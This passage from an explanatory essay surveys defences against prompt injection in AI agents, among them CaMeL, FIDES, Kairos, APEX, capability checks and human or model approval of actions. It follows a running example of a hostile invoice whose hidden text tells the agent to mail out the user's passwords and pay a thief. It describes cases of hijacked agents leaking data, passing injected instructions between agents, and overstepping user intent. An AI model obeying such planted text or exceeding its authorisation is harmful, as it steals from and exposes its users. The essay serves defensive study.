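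These examples show that an agent can keep much of its usefulness under narrow grants, but they come from companies that sell agents or systems for containing them, and none includes data on how many tasks fail under the restrictions. The approach works best when somebody can say beforehand what a task needs, and less well for a vague request such as "find out why my computer is slow", where the agent discovers what it needs along the way.

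*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, discusses granting each permission only when a task requires it and revoking it straight afterwards. It treats this as an open research problem, partly because many useful tasks recur. An agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day must either keep its permission or interrupt the user daily to ask for it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and found the research weak on revoking permissions and on controls for agents in everyday use.

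The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, so a simpler rule is to withhold at least one of them. This rule works well for the password file, but stealing the payment requires no private data, only an untrusted invoice and the power to pay.

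For the invoice, a user could let the agent read only that PDF, withhold the mail tool, and give it a credential for a single payment of up to 1,200 euros. The agent could still read, record and pay the bill, but it couldn't leak the passwords, and a mistake could cost no more than the bill. However, it would still take the account number from the PDF.

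## Tracking where the agent's information came from

A narrow credential limits how much the agent can pay, but the accounting service can't tell from it who supplied the account number. Some researchers therefore draw the trust boundary around content instead of the agent's process. The agent's software records which sources have contributed to the context and checks that record before each action. The result of this check doesn't depend on whether the agent runs on the laptop or its request arrives from 127.0.0.1.

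### A same-origin policy for agents

Trail of Bits proposed a simple version of this alongside its attacks on agentic browsers. For each chat session, the browser keeps a list of origins. It adds the origin of every page that a tool loads, and counts every file as an origin of its own. The length of the list determines where the agent may send requests:

- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
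- If there is one origin on it, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If there are several, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

Unlike the browser's own rule, this one restricts sending, because an agent can leak what it has read just by opening a web address.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find a recipe on one site and put the ingredients in a basket at an online supermarket. The list starts empty, so the agent can open the recipe. The recipe site is then the only origin on the list, so the browser blocks the supermarket. If the agent starts at the supermarket instead, it can't open the recipe. A malicious recipe could make the agent order the wrong things, but the rule blocks the task even when the recipe is harmless.

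In the invoice example, once the agent has read the PDF, the PDF is the only origin on the list. A file has no server to receive requests, so the agent can't contact anything, including the accounting service at http://localhost:8080. This prevents the theft only by blocking every payment that depends on an invoice.

The rule is also too loose for sites such as Instagram, which serve strangers' messages from the same origin as the user's own. The agent may still send requests there, and Trail of Bits notes that stolen data can leave through Instagram's own chat. For web search, the rule is too strict. Trail of Bits would count a search as several origins and allow it only while the list is empty. Taken literally, this would let the agent search but not open any of the results. Trail of Bits presents the idea as a long-term direction that needs more research, which seems right.

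### Chrome's origin sets

Google chose a looser design for the agent in Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) says an agent must be able to do tasks such as collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. For each task, a "gating function" that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. It sorts them into read-only origins, whose content the model may see, and read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

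In the supermarket example, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket site read-writable. The agent could then finish the task, and a malicious recipe could affect the basket but couldn't send the agent to the user's bank. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, since an address the model makes up could contain private data. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly.

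Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers, including Chrome with Gemini, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In their attack, a hostile page contains a frame from another site where the user has private data. The page also contains hidden instructions for the agent to include the framed content when the user asks for a summary, and to enter it in a form that submits itself.

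The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so a successful prompt injection could have done the same in those browsers. The Chrome result is consistent with a first version that did not yet limit which origins the model could read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

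Even the complete design would not prevent the invoice theft. If the user shares the PDF and asks the agent to pay the invoice on the accounting service's web page, that page is plainly relevant and has to be read-writable, so the agent can type the stranger's account number into it. The origin sets control which sites data may reach, but this theft depends on which account number the agent enters on the right site. Chrome's agent tries to pause for the user before any payment, which may prevent the loss, but that safeguard is separate from the origin sets.

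### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and computes a new label for anything derived from it. Unlike a download mark, which stays on the file, these labels are supposed to follow the contents. The mathematics goes back to a model Dorothy Denning published in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to agents.

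The integrity label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The secrecy label records whether it is public or secret. A finer version of the secrecy label lists who may read the data. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source, so anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Similarly, if Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

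Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the rules compactly. Write ℓ(x) for the label of x, ⊔ for combining two labels, and ⊑ for "is no more restricted than". For integrity, T ⊑ U, but U ⊑ T is false. If z is derived from x and y, then:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), and so T ⊔ U = U

A tool call f(a₁, …, aₙ) may go ahead only if:

ℓ(f) ⊑ π(f), and ℓ(aᵢ) ⊑ π(aᵢ) for every argument aᵢ

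Here ℓ(f) is the label of the context in which the model chose the call, and π is the most restricted label that the policy accepts. Suppose the policy for payments accepts only T, both for the decision to pay and for the account number. The stranger's number then goes through these steps:

1. The user's request has the label T, and so does the context.
2. The agent reads the PDF, which has the label U. The context becomes T ⊔ U = U.
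3. The model produces a payment call with the stranger's account number. Nobody can reliably tell which words in the context led to which words in the output, so the call and all its arguments get the label U.
4. The policy requires U ⊑ T. That is false, so the software blocks the payment.

The software never judges whether the PDF looks hostile, so better wording doesn't help the attacker. The password file's label lists the user as the only permitted reader, so a secrecy policy blocks any message that would send its contents to an outside address. Costa and colleagues caution that although labels stop data from flowing directly into a forbidden place, someone who can watch the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer a little about the data.

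The same steps block a legitimate invoice. They would even block a payment to an account number that the user typed into the request, because by step 3 the PDF has lowered the label of everything the model writes. Later designs are therefore meant to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed a Google DeepMind paper as a break from two and a half years of very little progress. The paper's system, CaMeL, builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

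A planner model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, here called the reader, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it, and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the results in variables that the planner never sees. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

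```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
details = reader("Find the account number and the amount", invoice)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The planner finishes writing this program before anything opens the PDF. The hidden instruction to mail out the passwords reaches only the reader, which can't send mail, and the program has no step that does. Untrusted data can affect which of the planner's branches runs, such as "pay only if the amount is under 2,000 euros", but it can't add a new step.

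The stranger can still make the reader return the wrong account number, and the program will pass that number to the payment tool. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the call, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), these checks can catch an altered recipient address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which has to permit mail in general if the agent needs it.

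A policy for the accounting service could deny any payment whose account number came from the PDF. This would stop the theft, but it would also block every legitimate payment to an account that appears only on an invoice.

CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the reader. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical task CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, where tokens are the units of text that models process. Some tasks are also hard to plan without seeing the content first. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen. Before the reader has looked at anything, the planner has to write loops and branches for whatever might appear on the screen.

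Peters-Gill and colleagues found a subtler problem when one agent instructs another. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never saw that text, but its program pasted the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to that address.

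This is the local-trust inference again, except that the agent trusts the content because it came from another of the user's agents rather than from this machine. The experiment ran without security policies, which might have caught the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected on its own, and 0.0% with the separate channels. So existing attacks rarely exploit this gap.

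### FIDES: the planner may look, at a price

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has a planner that works step by step like an ordinary agent instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns data with a more restricted label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated reader extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but that makes the context's label more restricted from then on.

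With the invoice, the planner can ask the reader for the account number and pass the resulting variable to the payment tool without seeing the invoice or the number. The decision to pay now has the label T, because only the user's request influenced it, and the account number has the label U. Even with these accurate labels, a policy that checks only the decision would allow a payment to a thief's account, while one that also checks the account number would block a payment to an honest supplier.

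Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With policies enforced and GPT-4o as the model, no attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself.

Two details make the perfect score less convincing. The policies did not check tool arguments, so the tests give little evidence about whether the rule would stop an attacker from changing the account number in a payment the user requested. The researchers also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. That is a fair way to test the rule, but people who install an agent at home have no list of the fields an attacker will use.

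The cost in honest work was considerable. This is the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | No defence | Labels, with everything in the context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES did worse there only because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

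### Kairos: hold the action and decide later

Both CaMeL and FIDES require control over the agent's inner workings, which users of a closed commercial agent don't have. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the check outside the agent. Kairos runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and monitors every file operation and network request that leaves the machine. At that level, a tool call looks the same as a script the agent wrote, so the agent can't get around the monitor by writing its own program.

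Kairos runs outside the model and can't follow labels through it, so it compares values instead. It keeps a list of values that came from trusted sources, such as the user's request. When the agent tries to act, Kairos checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a destination, exactly match values on the list, ignoring capitals and spaces. If they match and the action leaks nothing secret, Kairos releases it. If a rule forbids the action, Kairos refuses it. It defers everything else.

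Kairos defers an action by keeping it from taking effect while the agent carries on. File changes go to a temporary copy of the working folder. Kairos holds any request that would change something elsewhere, and the agent gets a stand-in reply. Later, a separate language model reads the user's task, the held actions and the origin of each value, then releases or discards each action.

Hempel and colleagues give an example where waiting helps. A web guide tells a coding agent to install a Git hook, a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project, as many honest guides do. Kairos holds the change, and the agent continues working and saves a version. The hook then runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. Kairos refuses that request outright, and the reviewing model uses the attempt as evidence to discard the hook.

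Waiting doesn't produce any such evidence about the invoice. The account number is not in the user's request, so Kairos defers the payment. The review then shows that the number came from the PDF and not from the user, but this would also be true of a legitimate invoice. The reviewing model has to guess or look for something odd in the text, which the attacker controls.

Kairos handles the stranger's bank details well once the agent has saved them to its own notes. A file that the agent writes inherits the combined labels of everything the agent had read before writing it, so the bank details are still labeled untrusted a month later.

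### APEX: a contract written in advance

*APEX* (2026) falls between CaMeL's fixed program and Kairos's outside check. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each argument's value may come from. The agent chooses the order of the steps.

When the agent proposes an action, APEX tries to rebuild every argument from the contract and the recorded tool results, and refuses the action if it can't. In the paper's running example, the task calls for the bank number from the table row with the highest value. Hostile text gets the agent to add bank numbers from other rows and an extra recipient. The contract accounts for neither, so APEX refuses the action before any data leaves.

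APEX also plants decoys, which are unpredictable tokens placed in parts of the untrusted content that a legitimate run would never carry into an action. If a token turns up in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that the task gave it no reason to use. How much the decoys add depends on the attack. On a benchmark where attackers supply extra tools, the contract provided all the protection, and removing the decoys changed nothing. On MCPTox, which hides attacks in the descriptions of MCP tools, attacks succeeded 6.45% of the time without the decoys, 4.15% without the contract check, and never with both.

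For the invoice, the contract would be to pay the account number given in the PDF, and the stranger's number satisfies it. *APEX* places such cases outside its threat model because the user authorised both the action and the source, and says they need a policy written for the task. It also concedes that a request like "execute the TODOs in this email" can't be fully expressed in a contract beforehand.

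### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Hempel and colleagues and *APEX* each ran their own system and CaMeL on AgentDojo. They used different models, so each row makes sense only against the undefended agent in the same row:

| System and tester | Agent's model | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 82.7%, 38.0% | 47.0%, 0.2% |
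| Kairos, tested by Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 82.7%, 85.1% | 47.0%, 2.7% |
| CaMeL, tested in *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7%, 76.3% | 17.0%, 1.1% |
| APEX, tested in *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7%, 86.6% | 17.0%, 0.0% |

The two results for CaMeL differ widely, perhaps partly because a better planner writes better programs. Hempel and colleagues also enforced CaMeL's security policies, and a run with weaker policies would complete more tasks but let more attacks through. Anyone who quotes a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion should say which policies were on.

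Kairos used 17.7% more tokens than an undefended agent in runs without attacks and 33.6% more under attack, both small increases compared with CaMeL's. Its monitor added about two milliseconds to each file operation. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so these tests connected Kairos through an adapter that named each tool and its arguments. This gave Kairos more information than it would have at the real boundary, where it would see only files and requests. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, so Kairos's small lead over the undefended agent in tasks completed is probably noise.

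Kairos did worse on other benchmarks. On open-ended tasks, where the agent works out what to do as it goes, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, but under attack the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this test because it fixes its program before the task begins. When an attacker rewrote each text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks got past Kairos, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document.

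APEX blocked every attack on five of its six benchmarks and let 0.56% through on the sixth. None of three adaptive attacks succeeded. The researchers measured computing use on three of the benchmarks, and APEX used more than most of the alternatives on two of them.

### When the document is supposed to matter

The user wants the invoice to affect the payment, so a rule that keeps untrusted text from influencing actions also blocks legitimate work. Every exception to the rule gives an attacker a way to influence those actions again. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse every action it would otherwise have deferred, task completion fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required it to follow instructions in a file, which its policy is meant to block. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that three of AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks were impossible without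 an exception, for the same reason.

This objection is correct for the bank details. The supplier and the thief send the same kind of document by the same route, so their account numbers get the same label. The label records where a number came from and can't show whether it is the right one. Still, designers have three ways to make the exceptions much narrower than "trust the invoice".

The first is to separate the planner from the reader, which stops untrusted content from influencing the plan when the task doesn't require it. If the user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, the planner can set every step in advance. A hostile email can spoil the summary but can't change the recipient. By Costa and colleagues' count, only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks require the planner to see the data before choosing its actions, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks. Many attacks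 also need a step that a legitimate plan would never contain. *The LLMbda Calculus* puts 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack in that group.

A system can also restrict the type of value that passes from the untrusted text to the planner. Suppose the agent has to book a meeting if an email asks for one. FIDES can limit the model that reads the emails to answering yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer because the attacker controls only one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its value in practice is unproven.

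Requiring the format of a bank account number would keep out instructions but not the thief's account number, which has the same format. A much narrower type that only lets the reader pick from suppliers the user has already saved would work better. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested something close to this on the banking tasks by refusing transfers to any account outside a list of six. The attack success rate fell from 4.3% to 0.5%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 79.7%.

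Three of the 576 runs ended in a successful attack. All three changed the user's password, an action with no recipient to compare with the list. The check would also have missed some emails, because it looked for a field called "recipient" and the mail tool's field was called "recipients". Both mistakes are easy to fix once noticed. A saved list could also help Kairos. If its owner declared the supplier records a trusted source, a payment to a matching account number would go through immediately, while a payment to the thief's number would still be held.

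No list covers a new supplier, or an existing one that really has changed banks. In those cases, the user has to endorse the data, which means telling the software to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish endorsing data from approving actions. If an email lists ten tasks, an agent that has read it as untrusted text needs approval for each one, but endorsing the email once lets the agent do all ten.

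Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. These figures assume that the human always decides correctly, and the researchers leave designing prompts that would help people do so to future work.

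The user should endorse only the account number, after checking it against something other than the invoice, such as last year's payments or a phone call to the supplier. Endorsing the whole PDF would also make the white text trusted and send it straight into the planner's context. Labels make the narrower request manageable because the software can show the user that one number, along with the fact that it came from the PDF and matches no account the user has paid before.

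## Authorising each action the agent proposes

A user who compares the account number on an invoice with last year's payments is checking one particular payment. Software can run a similar check on every action an agent proposes. Even if the agent has permission to use the payment tool, a program outside the model decides whether this agent may pay this amount to this account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a company's system but doesn't establish which specific actions anybody has authorised.

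### Capabilities

The classic alternative to ambient authority is the capability, which Hardy came to prefer. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and permits a certain use of it. Programs can pass capabilities to each other but can't forge them. The operating system may keep them where programs can't alter them, or they may contain a number too long to guess.

Suppose the accounting service issues a capability for one payment of up to 1,200 euros to the account the supplier has always used. The agent must present this capability when it requests a payment. If the hidden text leads the agent to name another account, the service rejects the request because the agent has no capability for that account. It makes no difference that the request came from 127.0.0.1 or that the user started the agent.

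This is stricter than a credential that limits only the amount, but it works only if the account number comes from somewhere other than the PDF. If the service issued a capability for whatever account number the agent had just read, the agent would have a valid, unforgeable permission to pay the thief.

Most agent software uses a much coarser control, a list of the tools an agent may call. Once "pay" is on the list, the agent can pay anybody. Some writers call this "capability gating", although it creates the kind of standing permission that capabilities were invented to replace.

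### What three agent frameworks check

Many developers build agents from a framework, ready-made code that includes the loop between the model and its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The audit followed a tool call from the model's output until the tool runs, looking for a check on the actual values in the call.

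All three frameworks restrict which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values the model passes to those tools by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the model's arguments. LangChain usually checks that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer the model supplied. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

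Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a tool that changes the account where a merchant receives its takings. The merchant's system was a mock-up, and a fixed piece of output stood in for a hijacked model, so this was a test of the framework and not of any model. LangChain ran the call and the mock-up recorded the attacker's account. When the same call went through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, the tool never ran. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes these steps:

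1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, has a value that the policy permits.
3. Any sum of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. An action with lasting effects has a unique key where the policy requires one, which helps to stop a repeated request from causing a second payment.

ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error. An early version had a bug at the third step, which refused sums above the ceiling. NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", is never greater than anything, so it got through.

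The corrected version of ScopeGate refused all 48 attacks in a prepared set, some of which hid invisible characters in account names. It also refused 29 unauthorised calls from a model that had 40 tries and was given the reason for each refusal. These results are fairly convincing because checking a call against a list doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but this is weak evidence about ordinary use because the demonstration's policy permitted only one account, and most businesses pay more than one supplier.

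Mellafe Zuvic describes the frameworks as confused deputies by default. That is a little harsh, since the makers of a general-purpose framework can't know which accounts a business pays. But they could make the framework refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplies a policy.

The case for such a check is strongest for cheap models. In a related test of 27 models, the twelve cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the fifteen flagship models. A check on the values gives the same answer whichever model made the request.

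For the invoice, ScopeGate would refuse the thief's account because it isn't on the list. It would also refuse a new supplier's account until someone other than the agent added it. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because a hijacked agent could otherwise add the thief's account to the list before paying.

Every payment also has to go through the checker. Developers can put the checker inside the agent's program, in a separate program on the loopback interface, or in a central gateway. On a personal computer, they can easily make the mistake of letting the accounting service still accept any request from 127.0.0.1. An agent that can run commands can then contact the service directly and skip the checker.

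### Delegation that narrows at each step

An agent may give part of its work to other agents, each of which needs some authority. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes recording each handover as a grant with conditions, such as an expiry time, and checking the whole chain of grants whenever an agent acts. Each grant should cover no more than the one before it.

Their example begins with Alice, a developer who can read a project's design documents and change its code:

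1. Alice delegates to an agent called Planner until midnight.
2. Planner delegates the reading of documents to an agent called DocReader.
3. DocReader opens a design document in which somebody has written an instruction to push the project's code to production.
4. DocReader tries to obey. The system refuses because DocReader's grant covers only viewing documents.
5. If the task really does require a code change, Planner can make a separate grant to a coding agent called Copilot.

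The document can still influence what DocReader writes, but it can't give DocReader any new permissions.

Ibrahim and Li prove a general guarantee. If their system lets agent *a* use permission *r* on object *o*, then some human *u* exists for whom three things are true:

- *u* has permission *r* on *o*.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
- *a* has an active session in a scope, such as a department or project, that covers *o*.

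So an agent can't get access that no human in its chain had. The guarantee is weaker than the example suggests, though, because the three conditions don't separate viewing from editing. Alice is allowed to edit the code and a chain leads from her to DocReader, so the view-only limit has to come from a condition on the grant or from keeping the code in a different scope.

The checks are fast, with a median time of less than 7 milliseconds in the largest simulated system, which had about 786,000 recorded relationships. Ibrahim and Li measured speed but didn't test any attacks. The document could still distort DocReader's report so that Planner decides a code change is needed and authorises Copilot to make it. Every grant in that chain would be valid. The hidden instruction in the database of job applicants spread between agents in much the same way.

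The user could divide the invoice job similarly, with one agent that can only read the PDF and another that can only pay. Neither could open the password file, so the demand to mail it out would fail. But the reading agent has to pass an account number to the paying agent, and the thief's account number would go through as ordinary data.

### Which powers the agent may combine

Some rules limit which powers an agent has at the same time, instead of judging each action. The best known concerns the "lethal trifecta" that the Frontier Model Forum describes: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) introduced the phrase in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* to warn people who combine tools from different makers. No single maker can protect these users, so Willison advised them to avoid combining all three.

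The agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests with fixed rules. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it because no AI model decides which requests to allow. OpenAI warns that hidden text in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answers.

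It is hard to remove every route by which an agent can leak data. Claude's tool for fetching web pages used to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited the last of these by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuading Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

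Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea from stealing data to causing other harm. In any one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

A person or some other reliable check must supervise any agent that processes untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change state or communicate externally. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an assistant called Email-Bot to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. To prevent this, the developer can let Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or require approval before it writes to strangers.

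The two attacks in the invoice respond differently when the user takes powers away:

| Power the user withholds | Mailing out the password file | Paying the thief's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the PDF | Stopped | Stopped, along with the real payment |
| Reading private files | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Sending mail | Mostly stopped | Not stopped |
| Paying without approval | Not stopped | Stopped if the approver notices |

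An agent without a mail tool could still leak a password, because a payment can also carry a message. The agent could put the password in the payment's reference field, where the thief would read it.

As the table shows, avoiding the trifecta does not protect the payment. The Rule of Two requires supervision only if the accounting service counts as a sensitive system. Otherwise, the agent has only properties A and C, and the rule lets it pay unsupervised. Meta's original diagram marked that combination as safe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without access to private data. One of the people behind the rule agreed, and Meta changed the diagram.

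A service that can spend the user's money is surely sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and must lose one. Accepting invoices only from trusted senders fails if a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox. If the agent works on a test copy of the accounts, nobody gets paid. The remaining option is to limit payments to known accounts or have a person approve them.

Counting by session also misses attacks that span more than one session. If the agent saves the thief's account number in its notes on Monday and uses those notes to make a payment on Friday, Friday's session appears to involve no untrusted input.

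### How closely people look at what they approve

Asking the user for approval protects the money only if the user reads the request and is willing to refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more critically than permission requests.

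Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Neither point easily explains why the testers got worse as the session went on, as one would expect if people stop reading repeated requests.

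In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), which would include an accounting service. The least common was reading secrets (21%).

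Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. A survey can't establish the cause, but these figures give little reason to expect warnings to stop careless approvals.

People refused more often in a small study with plainly worded approval requests, although its tasks were too different from coding for a direct comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the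 group refused about 60% of those. About a third of the group approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

### Letting another model approve

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and automatic review by a model, with little way to see or control how the model decided. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to review actions, has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026.

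Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results or the agent's explanations. Hidden text in a file therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. A separate detector scans files and web pages before the agent reads them. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

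Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but inferred more permission from the user's words than the user had given. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the project's history.

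The results against prompt injection look better still. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts with 72 attacks, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves account for most of this result. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and near-perfect scores against fixed attacks have poorly predicted what an attacker who adapts can do. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence. He doubts that any reviewer could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch test files with a second package that steals the user's data.

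The invoice is also hard for this design because the reviewer wouldn't see the PDF. It would see the user's request to pay the invoice and a call to pay 1,200 euros to some account. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and gives the example of a job number that the user never mentioned, where the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Similarly, the reviewer couldn't tell the supplier's account number from the thief's, so it would block or allow both payments depending on how strict it was.

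### A confirmation for the changed account

If a person still has to decide, the request should give them the information they need. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. They recommend stating clearly what an action will do and whether it is reversible, and separating what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired.

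For the invoice, a confirmation along these lines might look like this:

```
Pay 1,200.00 euros to an account you have never paid?

Supplier on the invoice:   Lindqvist Paper
Account on the invoice:    ends in 4471
Account you paid before:   ends in 8820 (last used in September)
Where 4471 came from:      invoice.pdf, downloaded today

You may not be able to get this money back.

[Hold payment and call the supplier]
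[Pay the account ending in 8820]
[Reject]
```

It has no button for paying the new account. To pay it, the user would first have to call a number saved before the invoice arrived, then add the account to the supplier's record. This is deliberately inconvenient, but suppliers rarely change banks.

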